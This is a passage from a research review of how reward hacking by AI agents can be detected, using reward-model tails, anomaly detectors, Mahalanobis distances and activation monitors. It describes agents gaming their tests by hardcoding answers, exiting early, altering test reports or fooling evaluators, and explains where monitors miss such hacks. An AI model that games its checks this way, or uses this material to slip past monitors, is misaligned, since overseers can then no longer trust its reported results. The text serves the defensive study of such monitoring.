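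The proof works by making a very high reward slightly more likely. Suppose Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1, so the baseline's average reward is 1.5. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 per cent adds about 15 to the average, and the KL divergence from the baseline is about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 adds the same amount, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Using still higher rewards can give the same gain with a divergence as close to zero as one likes.

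With a light tail, high rewards become rare too quickly for this to work. If Pr(X > x) = e^(−x), raising the average reward by 15 in the same way requires a KL divergence of about 15 nats, however rare the high rewards are. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in average reward.

The outlook is better when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty provably lets the best policy's expected true reward grow indefinitely, so optimising the proxy is worthwhile despite its errors.

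The heavy-tailed result proves that certain policies exist, but not that training will find them. A monitor that scores each episode separately may also be able to detect these policies. In the example with rewards above 1,000, each high-reward episode is about ten million times as likely under such a policy as under the baseline.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that would earn an unusually high reward. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary output, but the baseline language model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing that text 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 but increase average drift from the baseline by more than 13 nats, so even rare use of such improbable text would be noticeable.

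But light-tailed errors do not make a reward model safe. Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls after enough optimisation against a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the errors are not independent of quality. Text that exploits an error in the reward model may also be worse for the reader.

A different measure of average drift can make rare hacks much more visible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to episodes that have become far more likely. Its order-2 version is:

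D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

For the hack that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, the Rényi divergence is about 10.8 nats, compared with 0.14 for KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a separate reward model showed that answers improved and then became much worse under a KL penalty, while quality mostly levelled off under a Rényi penalty. But the researchers had to create the heavy tails, either by raising scores to as much as the tenth power or by training a model to attack the reward model with strange sequences of tokens. A monitor based on Rényi divergence would also react strongly to a rare but legitimate new technique.

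### What actions reveal without the reasoning

Real transcripts give some idea of how often hacks resemble ordinary work. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate solutions from command-line agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4. The researchers obtained the hacks by adding instructions to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task as intended. In the most common kind of hack, a program passed the tests but contained no real logic.

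Bercovich and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each transcript was. They used three versions of every hack: the original, a "sanitised" version in which another model had rewritten the agent's reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and a "stripped" version with only the agent's actions and their results.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a much cheaper detector on the same transcripts. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each transcript into 128 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate whether the transcript contains a hack.

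| Detector | What it received | AUROC | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judge | Original transcript | 0.968 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Sanitised reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 judge | Actions and results only | 0.917 | 0.44 |
| Encoder | Sanitised reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 0.83 |
| Same encoder | Reasoning removed only for the test | 0.621 | 0.09 |
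| Retrained encoder | Actions and results only | 0.763 | 0.23 |

The judge and the encoder had different test sets, so small differences between their results mean little. But both did much worse without the reasoning. Removing the sanitised reasoning lowered the judge's true positive rate from 0.62 to 0.44, even though that reasoning no longer openly discussed hacking. Sanitising the reasoning hurt detection most for hacks that closely resembled legitimate work, such as a trivially simple method that happened to pass.

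An encoder retrained on actions alone tended to catch agents that searched for the test's checking scripts or for hidden secrets, so actions do contain some evidence of hacking. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing, opening and searching files, which honest agents do constantly.

Combining the two encoders hardly helped. In a sample of 167 hacks, the encoder with access to reasoning caught 143. The encoder without access caught 74, but the first had missed only seven of these. The second also added 43 false alarms.

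The judge reached an AUROC of 0.917 without the reasoning, so the encoder's 0.76 is not the limit of what can be detected from actions. The encoder has only 14 million parameters, and Belenky and colleagues trained it on a laptop. A larger one might do considerably better.

### What this means for detectors without labels

Both detectors had help that an unsupervised one would not get. The judge had instructions to look for suspicious behaviour, and the encoder learned from transcripts labelled as hacks or honest work.

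Labels matter because the best possible score for a transcript is the ratio of its probability among hacks to its probability among honest transcripts (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). An anomaly detector estimates only the second probability. It can show that an action is rare in honest work, but not that a fairly common action is even more common in hacks.

An unsupervised detector therefore cannot beat the best supervised detector that uses the same features. It could beat a particular supervised detector, such as this small encoder, if it used better features. But if a detector trained on labelled hacks catches only 23 per cent of them from actions alone, an unsupervised detector with the same information will probably struggle. Even at the encoder's error rates, if 1 per cent of episodes were hacks, only about 4 per cent of the flagged episodes would be hacks.

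Belenky and colleagues tried to discover kinds of hacking by clustering. They trained an early version of the encoder on a few labels, grouped its outputs with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters, and had a language model name each group. They then retrained the encoder with those names as extra labels. After three rounds they had only four names, and the clusters were almost unrelated to which transcripts were hacks. The adjusted mutual information between the two was 0.054, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Belenky and colleagues concluded that the names reflected the wording of the naming prompt more than the agents' behaviour.

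This is one failed design, and clustering has worked better on information from inside models. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) separates hacks from other responses by clustering gradients, which describe how training on a response would change a model's parameters. An expert must still examine samples to decide which of the two clusters contains the hacks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found groups related to exploits when they clustered a model's internal representations without labels, though adding labels organised the groups more clearly around hacking.

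The original hack transcripts in the *Terminal Wrench* data could also mislead anyone testing a detector, because the instruction to hack was still visible at the start. Belenky and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, reached an AUROC of about 0.97 from the first two actions alone. The instruction was enough for it to identify these transcripts without any evidence of hacking. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector had exploited the same kind of flaw in the DARPA data.

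Belenky and colleagues found that 34 per cent of the sanitised transcripts still revealed that the agent had been assigned an adversarial role, and removed those transcripts before training their encoder.

An anomaly detector could make the same error even though it uses no labels. The legitimate agents in the baseline had not been told to hack, so any trace of that instruction would look anomalous. The judge may have responded to such traces too. Its median suspicion score was 0.05 for the baseline agents but 0.94 for agents that had been told to hack and had not earned a reward by hacking. Some of those agents may have tried to hack and failed, so the high scores were not necessarily mistakes. But others had solved the task legitimately, and a test that leaves them out cannot show whether a detector is detecting hacking or only the instruction to hack.

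## Why is an unusual action not the same as a wrong one?

If researchers tell an agent to hack its task and it solves the task honestly instead, its behaviour may look anomalous even though it has done nothing wrong. Both unusual and common behaviour can be either gaming or honest.

| | Legitimate | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | A robot arm lifts a red block and puts it on a blue one | A sales agent logs an invalid sale to reach its quota |
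| **Unusual** | AlphaGo plays move 37 | The robot arm flips the red block upside down |

The two robot examples come from a Lego-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which the robot could raise by turning the block over instead of stacking it. The invalid sale comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Sales agents presumably log sales routinely, so one more entry would hardly stand out.

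An anomaly detector separates usual actions from unusual ones, while developers want to separate legitimate actions from specification gaming. The detector misses the invalid sale because that hack is in-distribution, meaning it resembles normal behavior. It would wrongly flag AlphaGo's Move 37, which was unusual but legitimate.

### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the program's operator might have made a mistake.

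Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, at 1 in 10,000. A detector that scored moves by their negative log probability under human play would give it a high score of −ln(0.0001), or about 9.2. But the move was brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had taken the program for a mere calculator of probabilities until the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, and it led to his only win of the match.

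People could not tell from the rarity of these moves whether they were good. They could judge the moves by the result, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and winning was what the designers wanted. The flipped block also scored well on its goal measure, but that measure was faulty. Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

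What counts as unusual also changed after the match. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own. Silver says that top players now study and use those new sequences. A detector trained on older human games would still flag them.

### Density depends on the description

Detectors usually judge rarity by probability density, which is probability per unit of some scale, such as per hour or per kilometre. How rare an action looks therefore depends on the scale someone chose.

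Suppose that honest runs of a coding task take t hours, with density p(t) = e^(−t), so that the average run takes an hour. A five-hour run then has a much lower density than a six-minute one. But the team could equally well record speed, v = 1/t, in tasks per hour. Changing the variable multiplies the density by |dt/dv|, which is t²:

q(v) = e^(−t) × t²

This makes the six-minute run look anomalous instead. A third option is to put t through its own cumulative distribution:

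z = F(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

Here z is the share of honest runs that finish within t hours. The slope of F is e^(−t), the same as the original density, so the density of z is:

e^(−t) / e^(−t) = 1

| How the team records the run | Density of a six-minute run | Density of a five-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Time, t | 0.905 | 0.007 |
| Speed, v | 0.009 | 0.168 |
| Share of runs at least as fast, z | 1 | 1 |

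In the last row, z is uniform between 0 and 1, so no run is rarer than any other. The same calculation works for any continuous variable with a positive density, because the slope of a cumulative distribution is always the density. Converting t to z also loses no information, since t can be recovered from z.

The team could still flag values of z close to 1 to catch the slowest runs, or values close to 0 to catch the fastest, such as the one in which o3 copied a file of answers. The density of z gives no reason to prefer either, so the team would have to decide whether slowness or speed matters.

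Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's verdicts should not change when the same events are described in a different but equally informative way. They prove that density methods violate this principle. For any continuous distribution with positive density (on a space without gaps or dents), one can choose nearly any set of scores and find a reversible description in which the density at each point equals its score. A perfect model of the data can therefore rank the points in almost any order, depending on the description.

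Fixing the overall distribution of the features doesn't determine which runs look unusual. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a reversible change to the features can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. A team could require its features to follow a standard bell curve and still find a hack at the centre and an honest run in the tail.

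Few people would choose the contrived descriptions in these proofs, but natural ones such as time and speed also lead to different conclusions about what is unusual. Le Lan and Dinh add that the features people use often come from processes that weren't designed for anomaly detection, such as the tuning of a camera's sensor.

The proofs apply to continuous data, while an agent's transcript consists of discrete words and commands. Renaming a command does not change its probability. But someone has to decide which commands count as the same, and Le Lan and Dinh note that this choice can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent spends 30 per cent of its actions reading files, spread evenly over 300 files, and 1 per cent deleting one particular test. If the monitor records only the type of action, a read scores 1.2 and the deletion 4.6. If it also records the file name, each read scores 6.9 while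 the deletion still scores 4.6, so the deletion looks more normal than reading any given file.

### Choosing a reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, had already given a definition that avoids this dependence on scale. They compare the data with a known reference distribution, μ. If p is the density of the data and m is the density of the reference, a point is anomalous when:

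h(x) = p(x) / m(x) ≤ ρ

where ρ is a threshold. Changing from time to speed multiplies both p and m by t², so the ratio stays the same. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods silently assume a uniform reference. That assumption is what makes their verdicts depend on scale, because a reference that is uniform in time is not uniform in speed.

The team must now choose μ. Suppose it expects anomalous runs to be quick and picks a reference with an average of six minutes, m(t) = 10e^(−10t). The ratio h is then about 0.25 for the six-minute run and extremely large for the five-hour one. If the team instead expects anomalous runs to be long and picks an average of ten hours, m(t) = 0.1e^(−0.1t), the ratio is about 9.1 for the six-minute run and 0.11 for the five-hour one. With ρ at 0.5 and the same honest data, the first reference flags only the quick run and the second flags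 only the slow one.

Steinwart and colleagues also showed that this kind of detection amounts to classification. Mix real runs with artificial ones drawn from μ, in a proportion of 1 to ρ. At any point x, the odds that a run is real are then:

p(x) / [ρ × m(x)] = h(x) / ρ

The best classifier labels a run "artificial" when these odds are below one, which is exactly when h(x) is below ρ. So a detector with no labelled hacks is equivalent to a supervised classifier whose anomalous examples are drawn from the reference μ. This equivalence lets researchers compare detectors on test data. But such a test measures how well a detector finds points that are rare relative to μ, so if a team chose μ badly, its detector could get an excellent score and still miss the hacks.

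Le Lan and Dinh favour ratios of this kind because they make the assumption visible, and describe the reference as an explicit guess at how anomalies are distributed. A good guess can improve detection more than an accurate model of normality does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal points follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the normal points perfectly has an AUROC of only about 0.86, partly because it also flags points far to the left, where outliers almost never occur. Moving the model's centre very far to the left makes it fit the data very badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92. Choosing that direction requires knowing that the outliers lie to the right.

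### Differences that matter for the task

In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), a paper on image recognition, Ahmed and Courville similarly conclude that a detector should flag semantic differences, such as a new kind of object, and ignore low-level ones, such as artefacts from the camera or image compression.

The task determines which differences are semantic. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that identifies objects should recognise the bed and would be wrong to flag it because of its surroundings. Ahmed and Courville argue that without a task to provide context, anomaly detection is "too broad to be meaningful".

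Ahmed and Courville criticised the standard tests, which often asked detectors to tell one image collection from another, such as photographs of objects from photographs of house numbers. Low-level statistics are enough to do that, and very simple methods did reasonably well. Researchers may therefore have been getting better at recognising the quirks of each collection, much as Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector did with simulated traffic. Ahmed and Courville recommended holding out one category from a single collection instead, such as one species of spider among several.

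In coding, a new library, longer comments or a different layout would usually be low-level differences, while whether the program solves the problem is a semantic one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a programming benchmark in which agents can easily cheat, for instance by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A program that cheats this way might contain a short table of inputs and outputs. Legitimate programs contain tables too, for things like country codes or tax bands, and the two tables could look much the same to a detector that records only the structure of the code.

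### Intent is not in the behaviour

For specification gaming, the relevant context is what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole can be a good sign if the purpose is to test a learning algorithm. Researchers who use a game as a benchmark want to know how well an algorithm can maximise the score, whether or not it uses a loophole. By that standard the CoastRunners agent succeeded, although it failed for anyone who wanted a boat to finish the race.

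Both groups could have the same recordings of laps and the same baseline of human races. A detector that receives only those recordings must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong for one of them. More data or a better density model cannot fix this, because the recordings don't contain the difference between the two cases. Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap arises for the same reason, since an organisation's rules about acceptable traffic are not in the traffic.

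Even people with a full transcript sometimes disagree about whether an agent has gamed its task. In one coding session from Deshpande and colleagues, the agent manipulated a timeout to meet the user's requirements instead of making the code faster. Changing a timeout is ordinary engineering, and it would have been the right solution if the user had wanted a longer wait. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and agreed on whether a hack was present with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but some cases still have no settled answer against which to judge a detector.

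A trusted baseline carries some information about what developers want, because they chose the examples in it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which looks for outputs produced by unusual internal mechanisms, states that its trusted set of examples defines normal behaviour. The developers' approval covers only the examples in the set. It shows that lifting the red block is acceptable, but not whether an unfamiliar way of moving the block is a better technique or a trick.

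### Would a better representation help?

The most promising reply is that the problem lies in the representation, the set of numbers into which a system turns each item before comparing it with others. A good enough representation might place a program that solves the problem far from one that merely passes the tests, while keeping programs that differ only in harmless matters of style close together. Ordinary distance from the baseline would then be a good measure of gaming.

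Larger networks trained on more data tend to produce better features for detecting anomalies, but a richer representation also includes more attributes unrelated to the anomaly. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) analysed a simple case with d independent attributes, each following a standard bell curve, where anomalies differ from normal items in only one attribute. As d grows, the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

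For example, suppose anomalies are shifted by three standard deviations in one attribute, and the detector's threshold allows a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If the detector uses only that attribute, it catches about 85 per cent of anomalies. With 100 attributes it catches about 16 per cent, and with 10,000 about 5.7 per cent, which is barely better than flagging items at random. The shift is the same size in each case, but random variation in the other attributes obscures it.

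Real data showed the same pattern. On a medical dataset with eight measurements per patient, Reiss and colleagues found that a diabetes detector improved as they added the four most relevant measurements and got worse with each additional one. They also tested features from DINO, a large pretrained image network, on photographs of faces. An unsupervised detector compared each face with its nearest neighbours in the baseline, while a simple linear classifier received the same features along with labelled anomalies.

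| What made a face anomalous | AUROC, unsupervised | AUROC, with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facial expression | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Hair colour, hair style or beard (average) | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The features contained most of the information needed to recognise an unusual expression or beard, since the linear classifier could use them to do so. The unsupervised detector had no labels to indicate which features were relevant.

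Training a detector on the attribute that matters helps it find anomalies. In a harder version of the expression test, the best unguided detector had an AUROC of 0.55. Fine-tuning the network on expression labels for normal faces raised this to 0.71, without any examples of the anomalous expression. Fine-tuning on identity labels instead gave 0.55 again. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) extends the argument to a hypothetical perfect model that could produce any representation on request. A user would still have to request the right representation, ideally the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one.

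A representation can also lack the distinction. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used distances between its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Scale reduced this problem slowly. On a difficult test with everyday photographs, a classifier given labelled outliers and features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC.

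Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. For one common distance measure, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but Li and colleagues had to use the outliers to find those directions. The best directions for one kind of outlier also made other kinds harder to detect. A team that tuned its representation on edited tests might therefore become less likely to notice copied answers.

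Adding a few examples of bad behaviour may not be enough either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Language models are the best candidates for a representation that includes intent, because they learn from a great deal of human writing about what people want and what things are for. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used one to assess whether the objects in front of a self-driving car or robot arm might confuse its control system, and the model's assessments generally agreed with human reasoning. Gabor and colleagues found a language-model judge highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. But both systems were given a description of what to look for,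 so neither was unsupervised.

Gaming can stand out by distance alone only if the representation was learned from something that depends on what people want. That could be labelled hacks, labels for the attributes that matter, or human preferences between answers. InfoRM, for example, is a reward model designed to keep only the information that predicts those preferences. The final detector may need no labels, but people have supplied the judgement at an earlier stage. This can still be worthwhile, since people can say which of two answers they prefer without listing every hack in advance.

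However, errors in those judgements would carry over into the representation. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that fooled its human evaluator by learning to hover between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Nothing in that evaluator's approvals would lead a representation trained on them to place hovering far from grasping.

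## Do a model's internal activations give a better signal?

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. These may contain information that the transcript lacks. For example, they might differ between an agent that writes a table of country codes and one that writes a table of expected test results, even if the code looks similar.

In experiments so far, detectors that learned only from trusted activations did well on some tasks and no better than chance on others. Systems that had also learned from human preferences or from descriptions of the hack gave more consistent results.

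### Mahalanobis distance

Many activation detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset while allowing for how the data vary. If s is the list of activations for a new item, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted baseline, the distance is:

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair varies together.

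For example, suppose a detector uses only two activations, x and y. In the baseline, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The formula becomes:

D² = (x² − 2 × 0.9 × xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²)

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 units from the centre in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

(2, 2): D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so D ≈ 2.1

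(2, −2): D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so D ≈ 8.9

The second point is extreme because x and y nearly always rise and fall together in the baseline. A detector that checked each activation separately would give both points the same score.

If the baseline follows a two-dimensional bell curve, D² has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that a baseline item lies at least this far out is e^(−D²/2), which is about 12 per cent for the first point and almost zero for the second. A team that wants a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag items with D² above 9.2.

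### A reward model built to expose outliers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to detect reward hacking. The distance is measured inside the paper's reward model, InfoRM, as it processes answers from the language model being trained. The activations therefore come from the grader rather than the model that might be hacking.

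A standard reward model reads an answer and produces a score. InfoRM first compresses the answer into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those alone. Its training aims to maximise:

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text of two answers, S is its compressed form, and Y is which answer people preferred. I is mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the preference, and the second penalises it for keeping any other information about the text. The constant β sets the strength of the compression.

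The detector then works in four steps.

1. Before reinforcement learning begins, compress a set of the language model's answers with InfoRM. Use them as the trusted baseline and calculate their mean and covariance.
2. During training, compress the model's new answers and calculate D² for each.
3. Compare D² with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each of the compressed numbers. Flag the answer if the chance of so large a value is below 0.01.
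4. Use the share of answers flagged as a measure of how severe the hacking has become.

With 128 numbers, a typical baseline answer has a D² of about 128, and the alarm goes off at about 168. The false positive rate is 1 per cent only if the baseline follows a bell curve. Miao and colleagues bring it closer to that shape by discarding baseline answers far from the centre. Honest answers that resemble the discarded ones could then set off the alarm, so the actual rate may be higher.

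They tested the method with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labeled answers as hacks by checking for severe repetition, overcautious refusals of harmless requests, and long departures from the question. In every combination of model and dataset, these answers tended to lie much farther from the baseline than the model's other answers.

The share of flagged answers also seems to be a useful warning during training. When a standard reward model provided the reward, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In tests with Llama 2, Miao and colleagues used this signal to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those from a full training run and those from a run with a KL penalty. KL divergence is less useful as a warning because it rises steadily both before and after true quality peaks.

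The test was fairly easy in one respect, because many detectors would flag an answer that keeps repeating itself. GPT-4 also judged each answer without seeing its reward, so the label shows that an answer was bad, but not that the reward model had overrated it. The experiments did not include hacks that produce a polished result, such as copying a known fix. The main evidence is plots of the distances, which show a clear separation but don't give true and false positive rates.

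### How unsupervised is InfoRM?

Miao and colleagues looked for the same outliers inside a standard reward model and found no reliable pattern. Outliers there were more scattered, and many were not hacks, so Miao and colleagues conclude that the detector works only in InfoRM's compressed space.

InfoRM's compression may explain more of the difference than better prediction of human preferences does, since irrelevant variation can hide an anomaly even when the relevant information is present. Better prediction probably isn't the main reason, because on held-out pairs of answers about helpfulness, the Llama 2 version of InfoRM agreed with people 73.7 per cent of the time and the standard reward model 73.6 per cent. InfoRM did better on some pairs from other sources, by up to about six percentage points.

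The choice of distance mattered too. Miao and colleagues compared three distances in only one case, and there only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacks from other answers. Under straight-line distance and cosine distance, which compares directions, the two remained mixed together. As with Polynomaly's detectors, finding out which distance worked required labelled hacks.

The detector is unsupervised only in that it receives no labelled hacks. InfoRM learned its compressed space from human preferences, so the detector could miss hacks that fool people.

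The distance also does not measure direction, so an answer much better than the baseline could score as high as a much worse one. Miao and colleagues found that acceptable answers stayed close to the baseline, but this might not hold if training improved a model much more.

### Looking for unusual mechanisms

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processes inside a model in the hope of noticing when it produces an acceptable-looking output for an unusual reason. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, explain that nobody would have to understand all of the model's reasoning or guess what might trigger bad behaviour. People could discard the flagged episodes or investigate them.

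Johnston and Belrose, of the AI research organisation EleutherAI, tested the idea on language models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models were supposed to answer correctly when a question came with a name like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it came with a name like Bob. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so one cannot tell from a correct answer which process produced it.

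The researchers trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter, with both kinds of name. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy work but not its hard work. A good detector has to accept honest answers to hard questions, even though its training data contained none.

Johnston and colleagues tried many features besides raw activations. One set, called attribution, estimates how much replacing part of the activations would change the final answer. Another comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They also tried several scores, including the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

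The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for detectors that had access only to the trusted data. A dash means Johnston and colleagues give no average for that model.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
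| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of active features never seen in the trusted data | – | 0.737 |
| Effect of rephrasing the question | Size of the change in the answer | 0.506 | – |

The rephrasing detector did no better than chance. The other detectors' average AUROCs are well above chance but low for a monitor. If the scores for normal and anomalous episodes follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 catches about 36 per cent of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and one with an AUROC of 0.74 catches about 23 per cent. If 1 per cent of episodes were anomalous, only about 7 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be correct, and about 4 per cent of the second's.

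Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test data, with the best average reaching 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in that data, which probably made their pattern easier to find than if hacks were rare.

### Which failures count

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, the "average" columns give the mean AUROC over the detectors the team tried, and the "best" columns give the highest. A team would need labelled anomalies to know which detector was best.

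| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best | Did Llama learn the odd behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 | No |
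| Whether one statement implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 | No |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks, including three that the table omits. On the other tasks, the averages for Llama were near or below chance. The results on the last three tasks are little evidence of how well the detectors work, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions, and so there was no odd behaviour to find.

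Another problem with the population task is that the correct answer was "true" for every easy question with an Alice-like name and for none of the hard ones, so an honest answer to a hard question differed from the whole baseline. The sentiment task is the clearest failure, because the models had learned the odd behaviour but most detectors still couldn't find it.

Some of the successes are doubtful too. Mistral hardly learned the odd behaviour in modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), but the detectors still had an average AUROC of 0.878 on that task, so they must have been responding to some other difference between the two groups of prompts.

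In the original version of these datasets, every normal question carried the name Alice and every anomalous one carried the name Bob, so a detector could score well by treating any prompt without "Alice" as an anomaly. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested the detectors only on names that did not appear in the trusted data. Detection using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations then got worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many tasks. The earlier detectors, like Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector, had scored well partly because of how the test was built.

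New names do not remove the problem entirely, because the model must still tell the two kinds of name apart to follow its training. On questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral. It may have detected an unusual process behind a correct answer, as Christiano hoped, or it may have detected a Bob-like name.

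Using several detectors at once may not help much. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and sparse-autoencoder detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve detection.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high. Detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also taught the models the odd behaviour directly, and a hack that a model finds while pursuing a reward might leave a stronger or weaker trace in its activations.

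### A monitor prepared for a known hack

Ustaomeroglu and Qu got much stronger results with the monitor they prepared before their coding model learned to cheat. The monitor uses Representational Effective Theory, a method that compresses the activations up to each token into 128 numbers. Part of the method's training is to predict the next set of numbers from the current one. For the monitor, they also trained the first number to indicate hacking.

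Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew which hacks to expect. A program could exploit the test software in three ways: by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests ran, or altering the test report. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 usable examples of reasoning and answers, of which 534 used one of these exploits and the rest solved the problem honestly. The researchers passed the examples through the original model, which hacked in about 0.25 per cent of its own answers, and trained the monitor on the resulting activations.

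Reinforcement learning then raised the model's hacking rate to almost half. The monitor, which had a token-level AUROC of 0.995, flagged a response when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. It caught all 278 hacks and wrongly flagged 14 of the 275 other responses, a false positive rate of about 5 per cent. If only 1 per cent of responses were hacks, the same error rates would mean that about 17 per cent of flagged responses were hacks.

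The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The instructions described all three weaknesses and told the model not to use them, so its reasoning often discussed the exploits openly. A monitor that read only the text might also have done well. The monitor also wrongly flagged some responses that considered an exploit and rejected it, and others that used the word "hack" for a placeholder answer, which suggests that it partly responds to talk of hacking.

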